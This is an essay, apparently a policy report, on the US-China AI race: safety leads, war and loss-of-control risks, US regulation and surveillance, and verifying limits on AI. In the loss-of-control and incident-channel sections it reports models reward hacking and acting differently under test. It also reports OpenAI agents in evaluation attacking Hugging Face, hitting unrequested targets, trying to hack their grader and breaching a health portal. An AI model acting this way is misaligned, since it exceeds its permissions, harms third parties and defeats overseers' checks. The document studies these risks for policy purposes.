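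Developers have sometimes used a lead to work on safety, which supports the argument that being ahead leaves room for it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when it was clearly ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview is another example. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, though only the company knows how much it gave up.

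Those were leads over other companies. American models were also ahead of Chinese ones throughout this period, but OpenAI still shortened its testing times. A company can't safely use a national lead to slow down if it fears being overtaken by another American company. Amodei recognises this in his plan, whose second step is for companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits. Some of that coordination would need the government's help to be legal, and President Trump has ruled out slowing down.

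METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which also suggests that the leaders have so far mostly used their advantage to go faster. Buchanan's sequence of a lead first and safety afterwards depends on somebody deciding to stop at the right moment.

### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that racing to superintelligence could end in defeat or war, besides leading developers to cut corners on safety.

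The simplest danger is that the United States loses, since at most one country can win. Rendall and colleagues also think that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing to superintelligence, and the United States would then have provoked a contest it might lose. This is less of a worry if Beijing is likely to mobilise anyway once it sees what the technology can do, because American restraint would then gain some time at most. The United States would also start such a race as the favourite because of its present advantage in chips.

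War could come through the security dilemma, in which one state's defences make another feel threatened. Making a rival less secure isn't always bad, because it can deter an attack, as the political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out. But if the rival responds, both states can end up worse off, having spent a lot of money or adopted more dangerous weapons. Scharre's example is the First World War, when German interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. The new weapon harmed both armies and gave neither much advantage.

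AI could make the dilemma worse because governments can't count it as they count missiles. Each side might misjudge the other's strength, and both might go to war expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one government considers sensible hedging can look like aggression to another. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to correct such mistakes, and a country falling behind might let a machine decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated that decision.

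Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would start a war to prevent its rival from reaching superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks on data centres might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Scepticism about superintelligence makes such a war less likely, but it also makes governments less careful about the AI itself.

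The third danger, losing control of AI, is the only one that earlier arms races lacked. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that a nuclear weapon needs people to operate it, but a superintelligent system would act by itself. Developers train models by rewarding results they can measure, and models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see that a model behaves well without knowing why, so it may behave differently once people start using it. Frontier models can also often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

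In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei writes that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Anthropic and other companies have had similar but less serious incidents. These incidents show why developers might want more time, though they don't show that competition caused them.

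A race would leave less time for working out how to prevent this, and draw money and researchers away from the problem. Rendall and colleagues also expect it to increase secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety. If several countries could build superintelligence, the least cautious of them might decide the outcome for everybody. Fear of losing could make even careful governments reckless. During the Cold War some Americans said "better dead than Red". Officials who felt the same about AI, whose enmity would be close to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, might accept a risk of disaster above 10%.

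Experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Even a small chance of losing control would matter a great deal, since it could lead to human extinction.

Unlike the other two dangers, this one gives the United States and China a reason to help each other, because neither gains anything if the other loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, Washington shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that whoever learns how to control advanced AI should likewise share the method, even with a competitor.

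## Has the race framing changed American rules on AI and surveillance?

Politicians and lobbyists often cite competition with China when they oppose rules for American AI companies, but this argument has rarely decided the outcome. Its clearest effect was on an executive order in May 2026, which President Trump postponed for 12 days and then signed in a slightly weaker form. Fear of China has also produced some strict rules, mostly about what companies may sell there, but it explains very little of the recent growth of AI surveillance in the United States.

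### California's safety bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions, such as being able to shut a model down, against catastrophic harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer.

In a letter to the bill's sponsor, OpenAI (2024) named China only once, when it argued that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China. It also argued that national security was a federal matter and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, though they would presumably have been more likely to move to another state than to China.

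Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and his veto message did not mention China (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used for anything risky. He also rejected one of OpenAI's main arguments, that California had no role in regulating national security risks.

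A governor can leave the real reasons out of a veto message, so private lobbying about China may have mattered more than the message suggests. But a year later Newsom signed a different AI safety law, SB 53 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). By then DeepSeek had startled American investors and the White House had published "Winning the Race", so the argument about China should have been more persuasive.

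SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. They mainly have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. These lighter requirements probably explain Newsom's change of mind better than concern about China does. The campaign against SB 1047 may still have had an effect by persuading legislators to require less the second time.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

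China was much more prominent in the 2025 debate over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than adopt European-style regulation. Arbel and Tokson recount that advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of an enormous budget bill. The vote is weak evidence that the argument worked, because at least one member who voted for the bill later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

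The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and it was clear that he would lose. Other senators cared about protecting children and musicians, and many Republican governors did not want to give up their powers. Some senators may have accepted the argument about China but thought these concerns more important.

Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order that describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy", he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

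In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal policy overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

States have responded differently. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the technology industry had asked for a veto. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's governor had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

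Congress now seems less likely to override state laws completely. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the leading House bill to let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones.

### The order Trump postponed

The executive order of May 2026 is the best example of the race framing's influence, because Trump gave China as a reason. The White House had drafted it after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how good AI had become at finding security flaws. Under the order, developers would have voluntarily given the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release.

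Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). He also said the order "could've been a blocker" (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

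David Sacks, who had by then left his formal White House role, was apparently the main person who changed Trump's mind. He called Trump that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to press reports summarised in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump. Both Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, replied that the two men had spoken to Trump only after the decision.

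Sacks also argued that companies would treat the voluntary review as compulsory and that a later administration could abuse it. Some officials used China to argue for the order. They warned that without a review, China could use newly released American models to attack American infrastructure, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks, was unhappy that Trump had scrapped the order, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*.

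Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. Like the May draft, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

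The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences: the shorter review and a small change in the Commerce Department's role. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but that Trump had signed "practically the same document".

The argument about China therefore probably helped delay the order by 12 days and cut the review period by two-thirds. But commercial interests may have done more than that argument to shorten the review, since some AI companies had already asked for 14 days.

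Years of talk about a race may have had a larger effect on what officials were willing to propose. A former federal official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that the administration's early hostility to "guardrails" had left it without a good word for the testing it now wanted. Officials might have considered a compulsory review if the country had been less worried about China, but this is hard to know because the administration also dislikes regulation for other reasons.

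The same problem arises with the pace of AI development. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump cited competition with China when he ruled out a slowdown, but he and his allies also dismissed AI companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to slow down, even without a rival.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the trade-off between speed and alignment most openly when he ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI. Arbel and Tokson report that he said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

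### Rules made because of China

Fear of China has also led the government to regulate American companies more. Export controls on chips are the main example, and they cost Nvidia far more than a safety review costs OpenAI. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' access to rented computing power abroad. A week later it blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips.

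Members of both parties now want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

However, fear of China has not led the government to block every chip sale. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

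Most of these rules limit what China can get from American companies and do not require developers to show that their models are safe for Americans. The June order partly addresses both concerns, since its supporters wanted to find dangerous hacking abilities before foreign governments could exploit them.

### Face recognition and the "killer application"

Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate about falling behind China in face recognition is the best-known attempt to cite competition with China as an argument against limits on surveillance technology. But he was more moderate than people often remember, and accepted that companies should get people's special consent before using face recognition.

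Congress had not passed a general law on face recognition before Zuckerberg's warning about China, and it has not passed one since. But an Illinois law from 2008 let people sue companies that collected their face data without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, and in November 2021, despite Zuckerberg's warning, it announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates.

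A May 2019 presentation to the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, calls mass surveillance "a killer application for deep learning", the method behind most modern AI. It describes streets full of cameras as good infrastructure for smart cities, and contrasts Chinese technology companies' open support for their government with the controversy over such support in Silicon Valley. EPIC obtained the slides through a freedom of information lawsuit.

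According to Forkast's *Covid-19 intensifies AI rivalry between China and US*, the commission said that an outside AI expert, whom it did not name, had created the slides and that they were not an official document. The slides also warned that China's use of the technology could be "draconian".

There is no good evidence that the presentation changed American policy. The commission wrote in its interim report later that year that government AI should respect privacy and civil liberties, and it condemned Chinese surveillance in its final report in 2021. The slides show that somebody presented the argument to an influential group, but not that the group accepted it.

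### Police and immigration agencies

American police and immigration agencies have nonetheless expanded their use of AI surveillance. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives its officers an app called Mobile Fortify, which 404 Media revealed in June 2025. When an officer points a phone at someone, the app searches government photographs for a matching face and returns the person's name and other details. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago said federal officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

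ICE also agreed in April 2025 to pay Palantir $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. 404 Media reported that some local police searched a national network of number-plate cameras, run by the company Flock, on behalf of immigration agents.

Ordinary policing has changed too. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that police in New Orleans had spent two years using a private network of more than 200 cameras that used face recognition to identify wanted people and sent alerts to officers' phones. A city ordinance allowed face recognition only in searches for particular suspects in serious crimes.

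Domestic policy explains most of this. Trump began a mass deportation campaign on his first day back in office. The budget law from which the Senate had removed the moratorium then gave ICE about $75 billion, so the agency had a reason to buy surveillance technology and plenty of money to spend on it. NEC, a Japanese company, supplies Mobile Fortify, so buying it does little for America's position against China. When the government pushed earlier for face recognition at airports, Trump's 2017 order on the subject cited terrorism as the justification.

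Competition with China may contribute a little to agencies' use of AI, because the White House tells them to adopt it quickly to stay ahead. But ICE would probably have used face recognition even if China had been bad at it.

Rivalry with China has made it easy for Congress to agree on protecting Americans' data from China, but it has not produced the same agreement on limiting US agencies' access. In April 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries, after the House had approved the idea 414 to 0. The same month, the House voted by only 219 to 199 to stop American police and intelligence agencies from buying people's data without a warrant, and the Senate never passed that bill.

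### Does talk of a race change public opinion?

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, tested messages about an arms race on 2,000 American adults. They published the results in 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Everybody read that analysts thought the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some people then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

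- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- The second warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

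On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. The articles mostly made little difference, but the warning that quoted Musk reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China did not significantly increase agreement.

This suggests that a short patriotic message does not easily make Americans more hawkish about AI. But the experiment cannot show the effect of mentioning China, because the control group, which was given no article, had also just read about the arms race. It also measured views on military spending, not on regulating companies. A better test would describe the same safety rule to everyone and mention China to only half of them.

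More recent polling gives indirect evidence. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both the rules and the lead, though they might answer differently if a pollster told them that a particular rule would let China overtake.

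### Does deregulation make the country safer?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, accepts national security as the goal and argues that cutting AI rules is a bad way to pursue it. Abiri thinks the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions:

1. A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows developers down a lot.
3. Being ahead improves security by more than the missing safeguards reduce it.

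Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country might permanently give up a safeguard for a temporary advantage. But a leader can stay ahead while others copy it, so a rule that slowed every new model would still set American developers back somewhat.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation. For example, he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, and cites a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But emissions rules directly increase demand for electric cars, whereas a requirement to test an AI model does not create an obvious new product.

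His third objection is that weaker rules create security risks. In the near term, they leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons that only state laboratories can make now. In the long run, countries could rush to deploy AI that they cannot control. He concludes that if each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other, both become less safe.

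Abiri's claim that good regulation helps innovation is clearly not true of every rule. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that after the European Union's privacy law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. But many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford lawyers more easily than a small app developer can.

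American companies also complain about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gives the example of laws that require a service to check users' ages but limit the personal information it can collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group largely assumed, so the estimate is weak evidence.

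How much a rule slows American AI depends on what it delays. The 90-day review in Trump's draft order would have delayed only the release of a finished model. The developer could have kept training the next one and using the finished one in its own research. It would have lost some revenue, and customers would have had to wait, but the country's most advanced AI would have been about as advanced as before. A rule that stopped training for three months, which is between a third and a half of America's current lead of six to nine months, would set the country back much more.

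AI spreads fast, as Abiri points out, and this also limits what American rules can achieve. If Chinese developers can release a comparable open-weight model within a year, a safeguard on American models will not keep a dangerous ability away from everyone for long, though it can give people time to fix software or prepare other defences. Rules that make companies protect their models from theft would help preserve the American lead, so even people who care only about beating China have a reason to support them.

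## Can the two countries compete and still agree on limits?

The United States and China can agree on limits while competing, and have already done so on a few points that required little sacrifice from either. They have not agreed on anything that would slow either country's progress in AI. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach, mainly because neither government could easily tell whether the other was cheating.

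### What have the governments agreed?

Neither government has published a signed agreement that limits AI. Both have described the same understandings in separate written statements, and their officials have described others aloud.

| Date | What they agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries from both governments |
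| September 2026 | To set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| September 2026 | To sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries | A written statement from China's foreign ministry |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remarks |
| November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |

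The 2024 statement was the first time China had taken this position on nuclear weapons, according to KIOS. China's summary of the meeting repeated the American position, the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reports in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. But the commitment covers only the decision to fire, so either country could still use AI to detect an incoming attack and recommend a response. A leader with only a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve the software's recommendation.

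The US and Chinese statements of September 2026, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The obvious difference is that Washington calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, and Beijing calls it "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it did not adopt the term.

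Trump had ruled out anything more ambitious before the talks began. He posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi then said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The outcome of the November talks in Shenzhen is harder to establish. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent then told CNBC about the military agreement. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military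 SI* (2026).

Bessent also gave two versions of the agreement in the same interview, which The Straits Times quotes. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" starts without a human. If an officer launched a swarm of drones that then chose their own targets, that would break the first version but probably not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

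### What would the incident channel do?

Bessent said before the summit that the United States had proposed the channel, which he called a "notification mechanism". The governments have not said when the channel will start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek news site InfoCom.

Technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Similar break-ins have already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether the breach was an accident or an American attack.

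Several things have to go right before a warning is useful:

1. The company has to notice the incident and tell its own government. Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to do this.
2. Officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
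3. Somebody with technical knowledge has to be available at the other end.
4. The other government has to believe the message.

The last step is the hardest, because a government that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. Technical evidence, such as records of what the agent did, would make the warning more convincing, but those records might reveal how the model works or where the victim's defences are weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

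Even so, the channel is a sensible first agreement. Neither country would have to give up any capability, and a false alarm could do both serious harm.

### Two plans for the rest of the world

China and the United States also have rival programmes for how other countries should use and govern AI. Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. Li warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*).

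Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi was still promoting it at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. The action plan is voluntary and favours work through the United Nations and international standards bodies, including the one where Chinese companies have proposed standards for face recognition.

The American programme focuses more on sales. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, and the Commerce Department opened the American AI Exports Program that October. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and the government can help with financing and diplomacy. The programme fits the White House's definition of winning as having the most users.

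Neither programme would do much to restrain surveillance. China's approach emphasises national sovereignty, which in practice lets each government decide how closely to watch its own people. The American order requires exporters to obey export controls, but it does not set rules for how police use cameras. A government that wanted to identify protesters could support China's plan and buy an American package without giving up that aim.

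### The companies' proposals

The most specific proposals for limits on AI come from American companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman do not say who would inspect developers or punish those that broke the rules.

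Their suggested measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they understand and can monitor their models better.

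Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but objected that the measure covers only pre-training. Developers can make a model much more capable afterwards without changing its loss. The figures for four OpenAI models, which appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, illustrate the problem:

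| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers to rely more on post-training, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. Developers could also wait before using a new model to build its successor.

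Developers could cheat on a perplexity limit as well. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because they think an imperfect standard would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it later.

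### Could Chinese developers join?

The mathematics applies to Chinese developers too. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for testing every company's models. The comparison would need some care because differences in how developers divide text into tokens also change the scores, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Chinese companies might even be easier to check than American ones, since outsiders can test any model whose weights they can download. But outsiders can do this only after a company has trained and released the model, and a company that wanted to hide a model would not release it.

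The limit would affect the two countries less evenly. Chinese developers are behind, so if they promised not to cross a limit set at the American frontier, it would be months before they had to slow down. They also rely heavily on post-training, which a perplexity limit doesn't restrict. American companies would be constrained first, and critics would say the limit helped China catch up.

Politics is a bigger obstacle. Trump told reporters after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of copying its models, and Amodei's pacing plan depends on tighter chip controls. In September, OpenAI called for international standards and shared incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, but one of the document's headings is "The United States should lead". Chinese companies would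 probably need Beijing's permission to join a scheme that American competitors designed and run, and Beijing is unlikely to give it.

The proposals could still help a later agreement. If American companies tried a limit among themselves for a year, the two governments would at least have a working example to discuss.

### What could inspectors count?

Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Only a few factories in the world can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and visit data centres to check that it was where its owner said. Satellites can spot large data centres under construction, and electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing goes on inside. Smuggled chips and chips from Chinese factories closed to inspectors would be a problem, but a country could hardly hide a million of them.

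Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one for hospitals or forecast the weather. Kaplan revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and many with far fewer. The following example, with rounded and partly invented numbers, gives an idea of how small that is. Suppose that a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and that a developer uses 30,000 of them:

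10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the whole project needs 42 megawatts, about 4% of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre. Inspectors could count every chip in such a data centre correctly and still miss the project, unless they could also see what each chip was running.

To check how an AI developer uses its chips, inspectors would need access to the developer's software and records, or special hardware that reports on what the chips do. This kind of verification starts to look like spying, because an inspector who understood a training run well enough to certify it would probably also understand how to copy it. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical work and a lot of trust,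 because each side risks exposing secrets.

Algorithms and weights are the hardest to control. A researcher can memorize a better training method. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors might find a model in use, but they could never prove that a country had no other copies.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AI may eventually help check whether limits are being followed. An automated inspector could in principle read all of a developer's code, report only whether it had found a violation, and then delete everything else. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, so they would need to build or examine it together.

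### What would a cheat gain?

A developer that violated an agreement could benefit quickly. Suppose that both countries stop training better models for a year but let researchers keep looking for better methods. At the end of the year, they would have a large stock of unused ideas. A developer that broke the agreement might need only one training run, or about three months in the example above, to benefit from them. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an "overhang" and would prefer to limit research on algorithms too, though that research would be even harder to inspect.

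Inspectors therefore have to find violations quickly, but they don't have to find every one. If they discover a forbidden training run in its second month, the cheating country has gained little and the other country has time to respond. The agreement has already failed if they take a year to find it.

The two countries would not gain equally. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. That ratio is higher than the sevenfold national gap because it compares only the leading companies. The extra compute alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, seems to cut that lead by about half. If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese developers would have nothing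 new to copy and would probably slow down too.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without a deal with China and probably keep its lead. The estimate is rough because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and it would become less reliable if Chinese AI started doing its own research. By the same figures, an American developer that cheated on a treaty could use far more chips than a Chinese one, so China might have more to fear from cheating than the United States does.

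### Agreeing without trust

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an example of rivals agreeing without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides of the war in Vietnam, and Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature. They cooperated because neither wanted more countries to get the bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked their nuclear material.

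The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If that is right, a limit on AI would be easier to negotiate between equals than while one country is clearly ahead. That would weaken the case for the United States building a bigger lead before offering China a deal.

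Inspectors also did not have to be perfect for the treaty to last. Iraq signed it and ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. Countries responded by giving inspectors more powers, and most countries stayed in the treaty.

The comparison with nuclear arms control fails for AI. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but they have so many ordinary uses that possessing them proves very little. Anyone can also copy a model, which is impossible with nuclear material. The least controversial part of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was keeping the technology from spreading. Chinese companies give away their best models' weights, so a similar rule for AI would require China to give up one of its main strengths.

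The treaty also let the superpowers keep their own weapons, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrict the two leaders. It would be more like the later agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles. They could verify those agreements partly by counting launchers from space, but AI has no equivalent of a launcher.

### Suspicion on both sides

American sceptics expect China to cheat, and some history supports them. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack American companies to steal commercial secrets. Chinese hacking fell for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. China has also used talks as leverage. It suspended discussions on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and its defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call after the United States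 shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Sceptics also worry that even an honest negotiation would give China time to catch up. Trump said after the September summit that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the summit's modest results may be about as much as the two countries can agree on. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

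The sceptics are right that a promise China could break without being noticed would be worth little. Their argument applies less to the incident channel, which does not require the United States to slow down, and to limits that inspectors could check quickly.

Beijing has similar reasons for suspicion. It complains that American export controls constrain its companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. The United States also left its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying, so Chinese negotiators may wonder whether the next president would honour an agreement made by Trump. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen talks, and the day after the talks Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.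 Beijing could easily see an American proposal to limit AI for safety as another export control.
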